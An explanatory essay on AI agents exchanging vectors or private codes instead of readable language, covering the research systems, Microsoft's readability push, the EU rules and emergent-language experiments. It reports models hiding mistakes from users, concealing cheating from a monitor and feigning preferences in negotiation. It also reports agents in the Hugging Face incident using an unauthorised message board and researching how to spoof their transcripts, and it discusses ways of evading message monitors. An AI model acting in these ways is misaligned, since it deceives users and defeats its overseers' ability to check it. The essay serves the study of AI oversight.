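| Text code | Tokens with shortened or agreed meanings | Any model that reads text, and a key |
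| Blended token vector | The tokens the sender might have written, weighted by probability | The same table of token vectors |
| Hidden state | The output of one layer for one token | The same model, or a converter |
| Key-value cache | Stored results from the layers for every token so far | The same model, a close relative or a converter, and a fast connection |

The simplest example of what text loses is the probability a model gave to the words it didn't write. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 55% and "Lyon" 40%. In text it will probably write "Paris", and the reader won't learn that it was a close call. CIPHER, a method from 2024 that Liu describes, instead sends a blended vector, an average of the vectors for all the possible tokens in which "Paris" counts for 55% and "Lyon" for 40%. The model could also write "Paris, or possibly Lyon", but that would take more tokens.

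A model's hidden states contain more of its working than its output does. The method in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) pauses the receiving model at a middle layer, combines its hidden state with one from the sender, and lets the receiver continue. It needs no extra training, and the paper reports that it gets better results than exchanging text, with less computation.

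The key-value cache is a model's working memory. As a model reads, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. In LatentMAS, a system from Zou and colleagues, an agent reasons for up to 80 steps without writing anything. At each step it takes the vector from its last layer, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary input, and feeds it back in. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes an answer in words.

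Zou and colleagues also prove that an agent that receives the cache gives the same output as one that takes in the earlier agent's output directly. They present this as evidence that the transfer loses nothing. It also means that if one copy of a model reads a document and passes its cache to a second copy, the second saves the time of reading the document but learns only what it would have learned by reading it. Any extra content has to come from reasoning steps that were never put into words. Liu's survey likewise distinguishes messages that help agents collaborate from caches that save them repeated work. Press reports about one such cache did not make this distinction.

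### How DroidSpeak became a language

When several agents work on the same material, each normally reads all of it from the beginning. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), a project of Microsoft and the University of Chicago, measured how long this takes. In one test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters took an average of 2.16 seconds to read its material and 0.21 seconds to write an answer.

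DroidSpeak speeds up the reading for models that developers have adapted from the same base model, such as one for writing code and another for testing it. These models store similar keys and values for the same text, so the second can load part of the first one's cache. When the researchers loaded all of it, the second model lost most of what its extra training had taught it. DroidSpeak therefore reuses the cache for some layers and recomputes it for the rest, which made reading up to 2.8 times as fast with little loss of accuracy.

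The researchers did invite some confusion by giving the system a name that sounds like a language, describing their aim as "enhancing cross-LLM communication", and writing that they envisioned an improved "language" for agents, in quotation marks. eWeek's *‘Droidspeak’* (2024) dropped the quotation marks and announced "a novel language" that let agents collaborate without human intermediaries. It said the creators had designed it for work such as logistics and running industrial operations. The paper describes no vocabulary or grammar, and its experiments covered answering questions, summarising documents and solving mathematics problems. eWeek also quoted an unnamed Microsoft spokesperson on a "new phase where machines communicate autonomously", so the exaggeration may not have been entirely the reporter's.

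The final version of *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference on networked systems, dropped "communication" from its title. The title now refers to sharing caches between variants of a model, and the text calls DroidSpeak an inference system (software for running models). The researchers tested eight pairs of models and found that on average about 11% of the layers were critical, meaning that reusing any one of them clearly reduced accuracy. They compare naive reuse to playing a video with software made for a different format. This comparison describes DroidSpeak better than the word "language" does, since the system's whole purpose is to save one model from repeating another's calculations on a text that both could have read.

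### Translation on demand

Supporters of vector messages generally accept that people will sometimes need to know what agents are telling each other, and they propose translating the messages on request. Zhou and colleagues call for reliable ways to turn internal states into natural-language explanations, and for hybrid channels that carry vectors for the agents and words for people. Drexler was more optimistic and thought systems built on his graphs could be easier to interpret than today's models.

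This answer is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' main argument. If converting a vector into English necessarily discards much of its content, a translation for a human supervisor loses much of that content too. And if a short translation captures everything important, the sender could have written it instead of sending the vector.

In principle, translating the agents' messages into English could solve this problem. Agents may exchange thousands of messages for each one that a person checks, so a translation can be far longer than any message it would be practical for the agents to write. It can also cover only what the checker wants to know, such as whether an agent is asking for money. But the translation has to be accurate, and a person reading fluent English can't easily notice what it leaves out. Experiments are needed to find out how well translation works for real agents'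 messages.

Liu's survey suggests that each message begin with a short readable statement of what the agent is asking or committing to, followed by the details in vectors. A cryptographic seal would prevent anyone from replacing one part without the other. This would be useful because, in one experiment Liu cites, checks on the text alone missed tampering with the cache. But the seal would show only that the two parts belong together. An agent could seal a harmless statement with harmful vectors, so somebody would still need a way to read the vectors.

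### No common format

A more immediate problem with vectors as a common language is that models from different makers need a converter to read each other's vectors. Of the eighteen works that Liu's survey compares, twelve assume the sender and receiver are the same model, and only two connect models with different architectures.

Engineers can build converters, but each pair of models needs its own, just as each pair of human languages needs its own translator. A shared vector format would reduce the number of converters, as a pivot language does for translators. Vision Wormhole, one of the two exceptions in the survey, translates the sender's reasoning into a shared format and feeds it to the receiver through the input that normally takes images. Each model must accept images and still needs its own encoder and decoder, which its developers have to train.

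Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, object that trained converters are hard to move from one model to another. Their method calculates the conversion directly as an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the sender's vectors without changing the distances between them. It then adjusts the vectors' size and ties them to the receiver's vocabulary. Such a transformation can align two sets of vectors well only if they already have nearly the same shape, and the paper's trial on four models from two families does not show how often that is true.

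New models would make any standard hard to maintain. When a company retrains its model, the vectors change and somebody has to redo the conversion, while English from the old model remains readable. The type of internal state can also change. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) needed a separate method for newer architectures that combine several kinds of state, so a standard for key-value caches alone would not cover every model already in use.

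Companies would also have to open their models to each other, which A2A was designed to avoid. A company that runs many copies of one model has none of these difficulties and can use vectors as soon as they save it enough time or money. For agents from different companies, the realistic alternative to English is a text code, which would still be limited to 17 bits per token.

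## The case for keeping agents in language people can read

A company that runs many copies of one model could switch the messages between them from English to vectors without its customers noticing, since the customers would still get answers in English. But staff and regulators could no longer read those messages to find out how the agents reached an answer. People who want to keep agents' messages readable mostly accept that English is a slow medium for machines, but they think the ability to check on agents is worth the extra tokens.

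### Three uses of a readable message

Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin set out three concerns about agents' private languages in *AI agents evolve their own languages* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). The article introduces GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on how agents' language changes.

Their first concern is monitoring. If the agents of two competing hotels agreed in English to keep their prices high, an investigator could read the agreement. If they agreed in a code, the investigator would see only that prices stayed high, which can happen for innocent reasons. Scribner reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. Because the instructions were in words, anyone who read them could see what they were for.

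The second is interpretability, by which they mean working out how a group of agents arrived at a result. Suppose a customer who needs a lift ends up in a fourth-floor room with no lift access. The log may show that the hotel's agent wrote "Room A has a lift", in which case the hotel's data were wrong, or that it wrote that the room didn't have one and the customer's agent ignored it. Stengel-Eskin and his colleagues add that the messages have to be faithful, meaning they reflect what the agents actually relied on.

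The third is interoperability, which means that a person can take an agent's place. If the hotel's agent breaks down halfway through a booking, a clerk should be able to read the exchange so far and carry on.

These uses require different degrees of readability. A monitor can often work from the gist of a message, and an investigator tracing an error can spend days on it. The clerk has to understand messages immediately and write replies that the other agent will understand. Translating messages on request, as supporters of vectors propose, might be good enough for the investigator, but it would not help the clerk unless it also turned the clerk's replies into vectors.

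People can't read everything that agents write, however. Someone who read one message every 30 seconds for a 40-hour week would get through 4,800, and a large group of agents can produce more than that in a day. In practice, other models do most of the reading and flag messages that look suspicious. Readable messages still matter because a person can check a monitoring model's judgment by reading the messages it flagged or a sample of those it let through.

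### Microsoft's report and its draft code

Microsoft made the most prominent recent case for readable AI on 8 December 2026, when it published a 65-page report and a blog post by its president. *AI safety can't wait* (Smith, 2026) warns that the most advanced models may soon become too capable for people to oversee effectively. According to Baronchelli, the report argues that developers should give agents more autonomy in research and development only if people can monitor them. It also calls for independent evidence of what agents do, because a model can write one thing and do another.

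Microsoft wants the US Congress to pass a law. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, lists the five steps it proposes:

1. legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities
2. safety regulation of the most advanced models, including government evaluations
3. measures against misuse across the industry, such as requiring cloud companies to know which customers are accessing AI models
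4. preparation for AI incidents and the ability to respond to them
5. closer international collaboration

None of the five mentions the language that agents use. According to an IBTimes UK headline, Microsoft wanted neuralese banned, but there is clear evidence only of a ban that Microsoft proposes for its own models. That ban appears in the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft AI, the division that builds the models, published on 14 September 2026. Scribner reports that the draft prohibits the models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes Microsoft's reason from the draft: "[I]f humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

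Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, by the consultant Hennis (2026), picks out the clauses on human control. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. They must not obscure the record of their actions or hide information from human auditors. When they work on their own, they must stop at an agreed point and may not restart without new authorisation. A message from another AI system has no authority by default, so an agent that receives "transfer the deposit now" from another agent should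 not treat it as an order. If a model can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

Hennis notes that the code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not those of other companies that Microsoft uses or hosts. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the code. It opened a six-week consultation and promised a revised version towards the end of the year, which is to guide development from 2027. In the draft, Microsoft calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how models behave now. So nobody can yet tell whether a model trained on the code would keep to readable language when a private language would help it finish a task sooner.

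### The dispute over Smith's claim

Smith also claimed that agents have begun to communicate in neuralese, a language people cannot understand, and that loss of human control has become a practical problem, as quoted in the Korean news report *AI 에이전트, 인간은 이해 못하는 '신경어'로 소통 시작* (정, 2026). *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* (Faisal, 2026) also reports him as saying that agents are starting to seek each other out and coordinate opportunistically.

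Posts on X repeated the sentence about neuralese to millions of viewers. In Spider's Web's *Microsoft* (2026), a Polish article, Oliwier Nytko objects that Smith's post names no models, links to no studies and describes no incident in which agents used neuralese outside research. Nytko also points to a political motive, since Microsoft wants Congress to act in the first half of 2027. 정 reports a related criticism, that the companies that drove the AI race are now trying to pass responsibility for safety to the government. The Trump administration opposes new rules on the grounds that they could weaken American companies in the race with China.

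Microsoft's motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and one of its proposals would impose duties on Microsoft itself, which runs one of the largest cloud services. The missing example is a more serious problem. Microsoft's report discusses a real incident, the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used an unauthorised message board. But those agents exchanged text, including shorthand and names they had coined, rather than vectors.

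Much of the disagreement is about what "neuralese" means. In Microsoft's broad sense, a secret message board full of shorthand arguably qualifies. Most news articles then explained neuralese as the exchange of vectors, and the public evidence for that consists of systems that researchers built for the purpose, such as LatentMAS. Smith's warning about reasoning is easier to support. Scribner quotes him as writing that leading companies' models are "increasingly doing their reasoning internally", which makes their inferences hard to monitor. Scribner also cites a report in The Information that techniques behind some recent advances reduce how much models reveal of their thinking.

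### Reading a model's reasoning and reading its messages

Researchers had already made a similar argument about the reasoning a single model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper had about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

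"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to think written reasoning is informative. The first is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of computation for one token. To carry out a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard tasks the text serves as its working memory. The second is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, which has let researchers catch models planning to cheat.

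Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because ordinary decisions by developers could end it. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning for looking good, it may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. OpenAI researchers saw this in a 2025 experiment when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. A model designed to reason in vectors would not need to write its reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended that developers measure how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

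The same reasons apply only in part to messages between agents. Messages are better evidence in one respect. A model can solve an easy problem without writing anything, but an agent that doesn't share another's memory can learn the price of room A from it only if the message contains the price. If the agents have no other channel, a log of their messages is therefore a good record of what the receiving agent was told. It is a poorer record of what the sender was trying to do, because the sender may omit or misstate its purpose.

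Messages are also harder than reasoning to protect from the effects of training. Developers can choose never to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, which makes the model less likely to learn to hide things there. They can't do the same with messages, because a task fails when one agent misunderstands another, so any training that rewards success also changes how agents write to each other. If the training also rewards speed, it will favour shorter messages, whether or not people can follow them. And a company that penalised suspicious messages might find, as OpenAI did with reasoning, that its agents kept misbehaving and became more careful about what they wrote.

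Messages between agents also differ from a model's written reasoning in who holds the record. One company normally has all of a model's reasoning. When agents from two companies negotiate, both companies have the messages, but each has only its own agent's reasoning. This makes it harder for either company to work out the other's intentions. The messages are harder to falsify, though, because an auditor can compare the two copies.

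Misconduct by a group of agents may not show up in any single message. One agent might ask for a list of competitors' prices, a second might send it, and a third might suggest waiting before offering a discount. Each message looks harmless, and a monitor would need to read all three together to suspect price-fixing.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but it doesn't mention the language agents use to communicate. Its Articles 12 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. An agent that books hotel rooms would not normally count as high-risk.

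Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must let people identify when a system may present a risk and monitor how it operates. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

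For stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Suppose an employer uses one agent to assess job applications and another to rank the candidates, and the first passes its assessments to the second as vectors. The employer could store every vector and argue that it had recorded the events. It could also argue that a manager can see and reject the final ranking, and that this is what Article 14 means by overriding the output. A rejected candidate could reply that nobody can monitor a ranking properly without knowing what the first agent passed on. The candidate has a reasonable case, but it is unclear from the articles whether "output" includes messages inside the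 system, and courts have not had the opportunity to decide. As Hennis points out, Microsoft's code leaves legal obligations unchanged, so it would not help either side.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose standards are mostly voluntary, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry standards and open protocols for agents and to advance research on their security and identity. In a concept paper the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how organisations should identify agents, control what they are allowed to do and keep a reliable record of their actions. This work mostly concerns who sent a message and on whose authority. A standard of this kind could establish which agent sent a message of 4,096 numbers, and when, without establishing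 what the numbers meant.

### Readable text can be false

An agent can write in readable English and still lie, mislead with true statements, or hide a second message in an innocent-looking sentence, for instance through an agreed choice of synonyms. Critics conclude that requiring agents to use readable language would give people a false sense of security.

Supporters can answer that a readable lie at least makes a definite claim that people can check against the facts. If an agent writes "I have cancelled the booking" and the hotel's records show that the booking is still active, comparing the two proves that the message was false. If a vector misled the receiver in the same way, investigators would first have to translate it, and the agent's operator could blame the translation. This answer works only if investigators have a source of facts that the agent does not control. Baronchelli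 mentions that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. A log that agents can edit is poor evidence in any language, so companies need to store logs where agents cannot reach them and keep separate records of payments, file changes and other actions.

Hidden messages are harder to deal with. A company can have another model rephrase each message before delivering it, which preserves the meaning and destroys most codes that depend on the choice of words. Rephrasing also takes time and can damage an exact quotation or a line of program code. Two determined agents could still hide messages under a readability rule, but they would have to fit them into text that makes sense, which leaves less room for them than an open channel for vectors.

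### A rule binds only those who follow it

Microsoft can set rules for its own models, but another company could let its agents exchange vectors and might offer a faster service. Smith himself argues that competition prevents AI companies from slowing down on their own, and Giella quotes him describing a race that "is being run without rules". By that reasoning, a voluntary code will fail where following it most weakens a company's ability to compete.

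The problem is smaller between companies because the receiver can refuse a message. A bank can reject any request from an outside agent that isn't in readable text, and the other side must then switch to text or go elsewhere. Vectors are most practical inside a single company, where no outsider has to accept them or would even see them. A law could affect those messages only if it gave inspectors access to the company's systems.

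Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also make a readability rule harder to enforce. Researchers built systems such as LatentMAS using their access to the internal workings of these models. According to Spider's Web, Microsoft's plan would exempt smaller systems and open-weight models from government tests before release. If a government enforced a readability rule through those tests, the rule would miss the models that outsiders can most easily adapt to exchange vectors. A duty on whoever operates the agents would cover these models, at least where the operator is a company that a regulator can find.

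### What a workable rule would have to define

"Agents must use language people can understand" is too vague to enforce. The simplest way to make it precise is to allow only text, which a program can check automatically. An alternative is to require that an outsider who has the log can work out what each message tells or asks the receiver. The two rules differ in several cases:

| Message | Text-only rule | Rule that an outsider can work it out |
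|---|---|---|
| A request in Swahili | Permits it | Permits it, if the outsider may use a translator |
| A designed notation with a published grammar | Permits it | Permits it |
| "Usual pick, A/B.", with a meaning the agents settled on themselves | Permits it | Forbids it, unless the log explains "usual pick" |
| A stored cache of a document that is also in the log | Forbids it | Permits it |
| A cache containing reasoning that no agent wrote out | Forbids it | Forbids it |

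The text-only rule gets two of these cases wrong. It permits a private code made of English words, and it forbids cache-sharing like DroidSpeak's even when people can read the same text. The second rule handles both better, but somebody has to decide who counts as the outsider, because a hotel clerk, a trained auditor and a monitoring model will be able to interpret different messages. A regulator could give a sample of logs to people who had not worked with the agents, ask them what the receiving agent would do next, and require them to be right in, say, 95% of cases. The required score could be higher for payments than for restaurant recommendations.

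The rule would also have to cover everything the receiver acts on. Otherwise agents could pass the test by sending a readable summary for the log while sending the real instructions as vectors. NLIP permits private formats, which make this possible.

How soon a person needs to be able to read a message depends on the action. For a bank transfer, someone may need to understand the request before the money moves, so a system should hold an unreadable message and ask the sender to rewrite it. For a search of hotel prices, a log that an auditor can read a month later is probably enough. The rule would need to specify which actions fall into each group, how long companies must keep the logs and who may see them, because messages that reveal an agent's mistakes can also contain a customer's medical history or a company's prices.

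## Do agents leave human language without being told to? Controlled experiments

A rule requiring readable messages would be easy for companies to follow if agents kept to English anyway. If agents drift into codes as they work, the rule would constantly interfere with that work, and somebody would have to keep checking for breaches. Controlled experiments can help show which is more likely, because the researchers know exactly what they told the agents and can change one condition at a time.

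Agents can leave human language in two ways. Training can change a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, so that it writes differently in every later conversation. Agents can also pick up habits from messages they have exchanged, while their weights stay the same. These habits last only as long as the agents can see the old messages or notes about them. The most famous case, from 2017, resulted from training.

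### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks at Facebook to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls between them. The items had different values for each agent, and neither could see the other's values. An agent could score up to 10 points, but both scored zero if they failed to agree.

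The researchers paid people to play the game online and collected 5,808 of their conversations. A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluently but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it practise against a copy of itself using reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat what it did before a high score.

When both copies learned at once, their wording moved away from human language. The score depended only on the items, so nothing rewarded good English. An agent that uses a word oddly normally scores worse, because its partner misunderstands. But a partner that is also learning can adjust to the odd usage, which then no longer lowers the score, so training doesn't correct it.

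Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by letting only one copy learn. The other stayed fixed after being trained to imitate people, so the learner had to write things its partner could follow. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, the learner also had one round of training on the human conversations. Its language still changed slightly. Its score on a measure of how well a network predicts what people write, where lower is better, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although this may partly reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. When the learner also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, it averaged 8.3 points against the fixed copy's 4.2. Few of the people who bargained with these agents seemed to realise that they were talking to machines.

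In late July 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook's bots had invented a secret language and that the company had shut them down in alarm. Many articles reprinted an exchange in which one bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. The researchers had briefly mentioned the problem in their June paper to explain why they kept one copy fixed. They wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. Nothing in the paper suggests that the garbled messages were meant to be secret or that they worked better than English.

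More worryingly, some of the agents that kept to English pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed them to do this. The researchers' safeguards had kept the language readable but had not prevented the deception.

### Codes learned from scratch

Facebook's bots started from human conversations, but in a separate line of research, neural networks start with no language and have to invent one. Most of these experiments use a referential game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an object, such as a small red circle, and transmits a few symbols. A receiver sees several objects and has to pick the one the sender saw. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training rewards the pair when the receiver chooses correctly.

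Researchers mainly want to know when such codes become compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they are combined. Suppose the first letter of a message gives the colour (A for red, B for blue), the second the shape (C for circle, D for square) and the third the size (E for small, F for large). Then ACE is a small red circle, and a receiver who knows the rules can understand BDF without having seen it before. If each object had an arbitrary label instead, the receiver would have to learn every label separately.

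The usual measure is topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, researchers count the features that differ and the symbols that differ between the two messages, then correlate the two counts. In the code above, changing one feature always changes one letter, so the correlation is 1. With arbitrary labels it would be near 0.

In the same month as the Facebook paper, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, reported that most of the codes their agents invented worked almost perfectly but were neither compositional nor interpretable. The codes became more like human language only as the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate. Dhruv Batra was an author of both papers, so at least one of the people who reported the divergence that startled newspapers was already familiar with it.

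*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews about ten years of this work. It concludes that a code becomes compositional only if the agents have fewer symbols than things to talk about. With 27 symbols for 27 objects, agents can give each object its own symbol, but with nine they have to combine symbols. Resetting the receiver from time to time also helps, perhaps because the sender then does better with a code that a beginner can learn quickly.

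Bailey and colleagues caution that the field relies on small networks and very simple worlds, and that its measures may miss some kinds of structure. Gilberti, Storks and Dai, in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, object that researchers have favoured codes with a separate character for each feature. Human languages often combine features instead. In Latin, for example, a single ending can mark both a noun's case and its number.

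These results do not automatically apply to agents built on language models. A network that starts with no language has to develop a code to succeed at all. A language model can already use English and many other compositional languages, so there would have to be some reason for it to switch from one that works.

### When researchers ask for a code

The simplest reason for agents to leave human language is that they are told to. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), researchers had several models create compact systems of symbols for reasoning, which people did not have to be able to read. Their software tested the systems and kept those that led to correct answers with fewer tokens. Experiments like this show that models can leave human language when asked, but not whether they would do so on their own.

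The same goes for experiments that give models an artificial language to start with, although how the language then changes can be informative. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) did this with Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) in *Searching for Structure*. The language had labels for groups of one, two or three shapes, with three kinds of shape and three colours, making 27 possible items. A program had generated the labels, such as "watopo", from random syllables, so they had no structure at first.

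Each agent had a list of 15 items and their labels in its prompt. Two agents then played a referential game for four rounds of 30 turns. The program hid the target item's label, so the sender had to work out a suitable one from the other labels. The label it wrote replaced the old one in its list, so the language could change with use. The prompt also recorded whether the last attempt to communicate about that item had succeeded.

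The receiver picked the right item about 70% of the time in the first round, against 25% by chance. This later rose to about 75%, which was not a significant improvement, but the labels became significantly more structured. In the most structured language, "su" came to mean one shape, "pepi" two and "pitite" three, but colours were less clearly marked, and "wipisu" became the label for three different items.

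The labels also grew longer, whereas people who play such games usually shorten their messages. People have limited memories and find long words tiresome, but the agents had their whole vocabulary in their prompts, and nothing in the game penalised length. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop, because a label that appears twice in a model's prompt becomes more likely to appear again.

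They then passed the language down through six chains of eight generations. New agents learned part of the vocabulary that the most structured agent of the previous generation had produced. The language became much easier to learn, especially after the first generation, but agents communicated no more successfully. Labels became even longer, and the share that were unique fell from 71% in the first generation to 52% in the last. The languages were adapting to the model's tendencies without becoming more efficient, so agents do not always compress their messages when they are free to change them.

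A later study, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), recruited 45 people. Thirty played the same game in pairs, and the other fifteen played it with Llama 3. The human pairs went from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the last. The mixed pairs reached only 66%, but their languages were closer to the human pairs' than to the models', with shorter and more varied labels. All the participants were told their partner was human, and nine of the fifteen who played with the model believed it.

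This suggests that having a person take part regularly, instead of only reading the log, could help keep agents' language readable. The model adapted to its human partner more than the partner adapted to it. But the person wrote half of the messages in the experiment, and a supervisor who writes one in a thousand might have much less influence.

### A notebook helps agents keep to a code

Agents also need to remember a code to use it. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) studied how different kinds of memory affect this. Two agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played 200 rounds of a referential game. In each round, the receiver chose among four objects from a set of eight. The instructions forbade natural language and required the sender to use the same code each time for the same object.

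All agents could see their last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The researchers also varied the number of possible messages. Two symbols from a set of five give 5² = 25 possible messages, and three symbols from a set of three give 3³ = 27.

| Possible messages | Correct with a notebook | Correct without one | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
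| 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% | 8 |
| 25 | 86.7% | 74.7% | 3 |
| 27 | 65.3% | 66.0% | 3 |
| 64 | 76.0% | 58.0% | 3 |

The percentages are for the last 50 rounds. Agents with a notebook and 25 possible messages did best, but the notebook made no difference with 8 messages and almost none with 27. The drop from 25 to 27 is probably mainly because agents had to agree on three positions in a message instead of two. Because there were so few runs, Talebirad and colleagues treat most of these differences as trends, not established effects.

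In theory, eight messages are enough to distinguish eight objects (log₂ 8 = 3 bits), but only if each object has a different message, which leaves none spare. If the sender assigned messages at random, all eight objects would get different messages 0.24% of the time with eight messages to choose from, and 29% of the time with 25. The agents did not choose at random, but they had a similar problem. When two objects ended up with the same message early on, agents with spare messages could move one of the objects to an unused message. With only eight messages, they rarely agreed on which one was free, and those runs usually performed poorly to the end.

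A notebook helped agents more than a longer memory of past rounds. With 64 possible messages, agents scored 52% whether they could see 20 past rounds or 40. An agent with a notebook and only the last 10 rounds reached 94%, though this was a single run. The notebook let the agent write down a rule once instead of working it out from examples every time.

These notebooks could also help a supervisor. The clearest one contained the line "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square", a plain-English key that would have let anyone who read it decode the sender's seemingly meaningless messages. The notes were not always reliable, because some senders kept reassigning messages to different objects, which also confused the receiver.

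### GlossoGen: a code that nobody asked for

None of these agents could choose to stay in English. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, September 2026) describes experiments in which agents could write whatever they liked. The main scenario concerns a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours and falls dangerously ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who is with the Veyru and can see its symptoms but knows nothing about its anatomy. Another plays a doctor who knows how to treat a Veyru but can only give instructions from a distance. The alien gets worse the longer they take to communicate, which makes long messages dangerous.

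The agents play many rounds, with a "postmortem" between rounds in which they can discuss what went wrong and agree on how to communicate next time. Schmidt Sciences says that by default the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the simulation. The platform includes other scenarios. In one, a spot-the-difference game, the agents' messages also changed between the first and fourteenth rounds.

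In one experiment, an instruction began as a full English sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent understood it and acted on it. The researchers stress that they had not told the agents to use a code. The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) quotes them as saying that opaque languages emerged even when agents had no need to hide their messages from onlookers.

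Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the resulting languages were compositional, and that agents could form new words from existing parts, as English speakers do when they add "-ness" to an adjective. This is a stronger result than a list of abbreviations, which wouldn't cover a new symptom. An agent that knows the rules can build a new message to describe the symptom, and its partner can work out what it means.

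The researchers call the results languages, although a message such as "@D8fB" might only be encoded English. English in Morse code is still English, because anyone with the key can recover the original words. A new language would have its own grammar and might draw distinctions that English usually leaves out. Having rules for forming new messages isn't enough to make a system a new language, because codes such as library shelfmarks have such rules too.

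The messages can also be short because the task is narrow. The doctor and the stranger discuss only a limited number of symptoms and treatments, and both know that every message is about these. Five characters from an ordinary keyboard allow more than seven billion combinations, far more than they need. To negotiate a lease in codes like "@D8fB", the same agents would first have to agree on many more of them.

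### Why the code needed three conditions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new languages developed only when the agents were under pressure to be efficient, could hold postmortems and ran on strong models, which according to the news report had to be the most capable current ones. Weaker models could not invent a language, but they could learn an existing one. New agents learned a language just from seeing others use it, and took an active part in working it out.

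A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests why these conditions go together. Suppose an agent considers replacing a sentence with a new abbreviation. If its partner understands, they save an amount of time s. If not, the misunderstanding costs them c. The abbreviation is worth trying once if the probability p that the partner understands is high enough that

p × s > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (s + c)

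If the abbreviation saves 30 seconds and a misunderstanding wastes ten minutes, the probability p that the partner understands it must be over 600 / 630, or about 95%. An agent that has never discussed the abbreviation with its partner can rarely be that confident. A postmortem brings p close to 1 because the agents can agree on the meaning before they use the abbreviation. Time pressure makes the time saved, s, more valuable. A stronger model is more likely to guess what a new code means, and is probably better at designing one that its partner can guess.

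The calculation also fits the finding that codes spread more easily than they start. A newcomer can see "@D8fB" in use, watch how the other agent responds, and copy it once the meaning is clear, without the risk of inventing a code itself.

For anyone trying to keep agents readable, the ease with which agents learn a code from each other may matter more than the difficulty of inventing one. A company using a weaker model that would never stop using English on its own could find that the model had learned a code from a supplier's stronger agent. Forbidding postmortems would not help much once the code existed.

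It is debatable whether these agents left English "without being told to". Nobody asked for a code, but the task penalized long messages, and the agents could address this in the postmortem. A team of people in the same position would probably do the same. Many real tasks have similar features, though. Companies pay for every token, customers dislike waiting, and software developers often have agents review their own mistakes. GlossoGen's conditions are artificial mainly because they are stronger and the same situation recurs more often.

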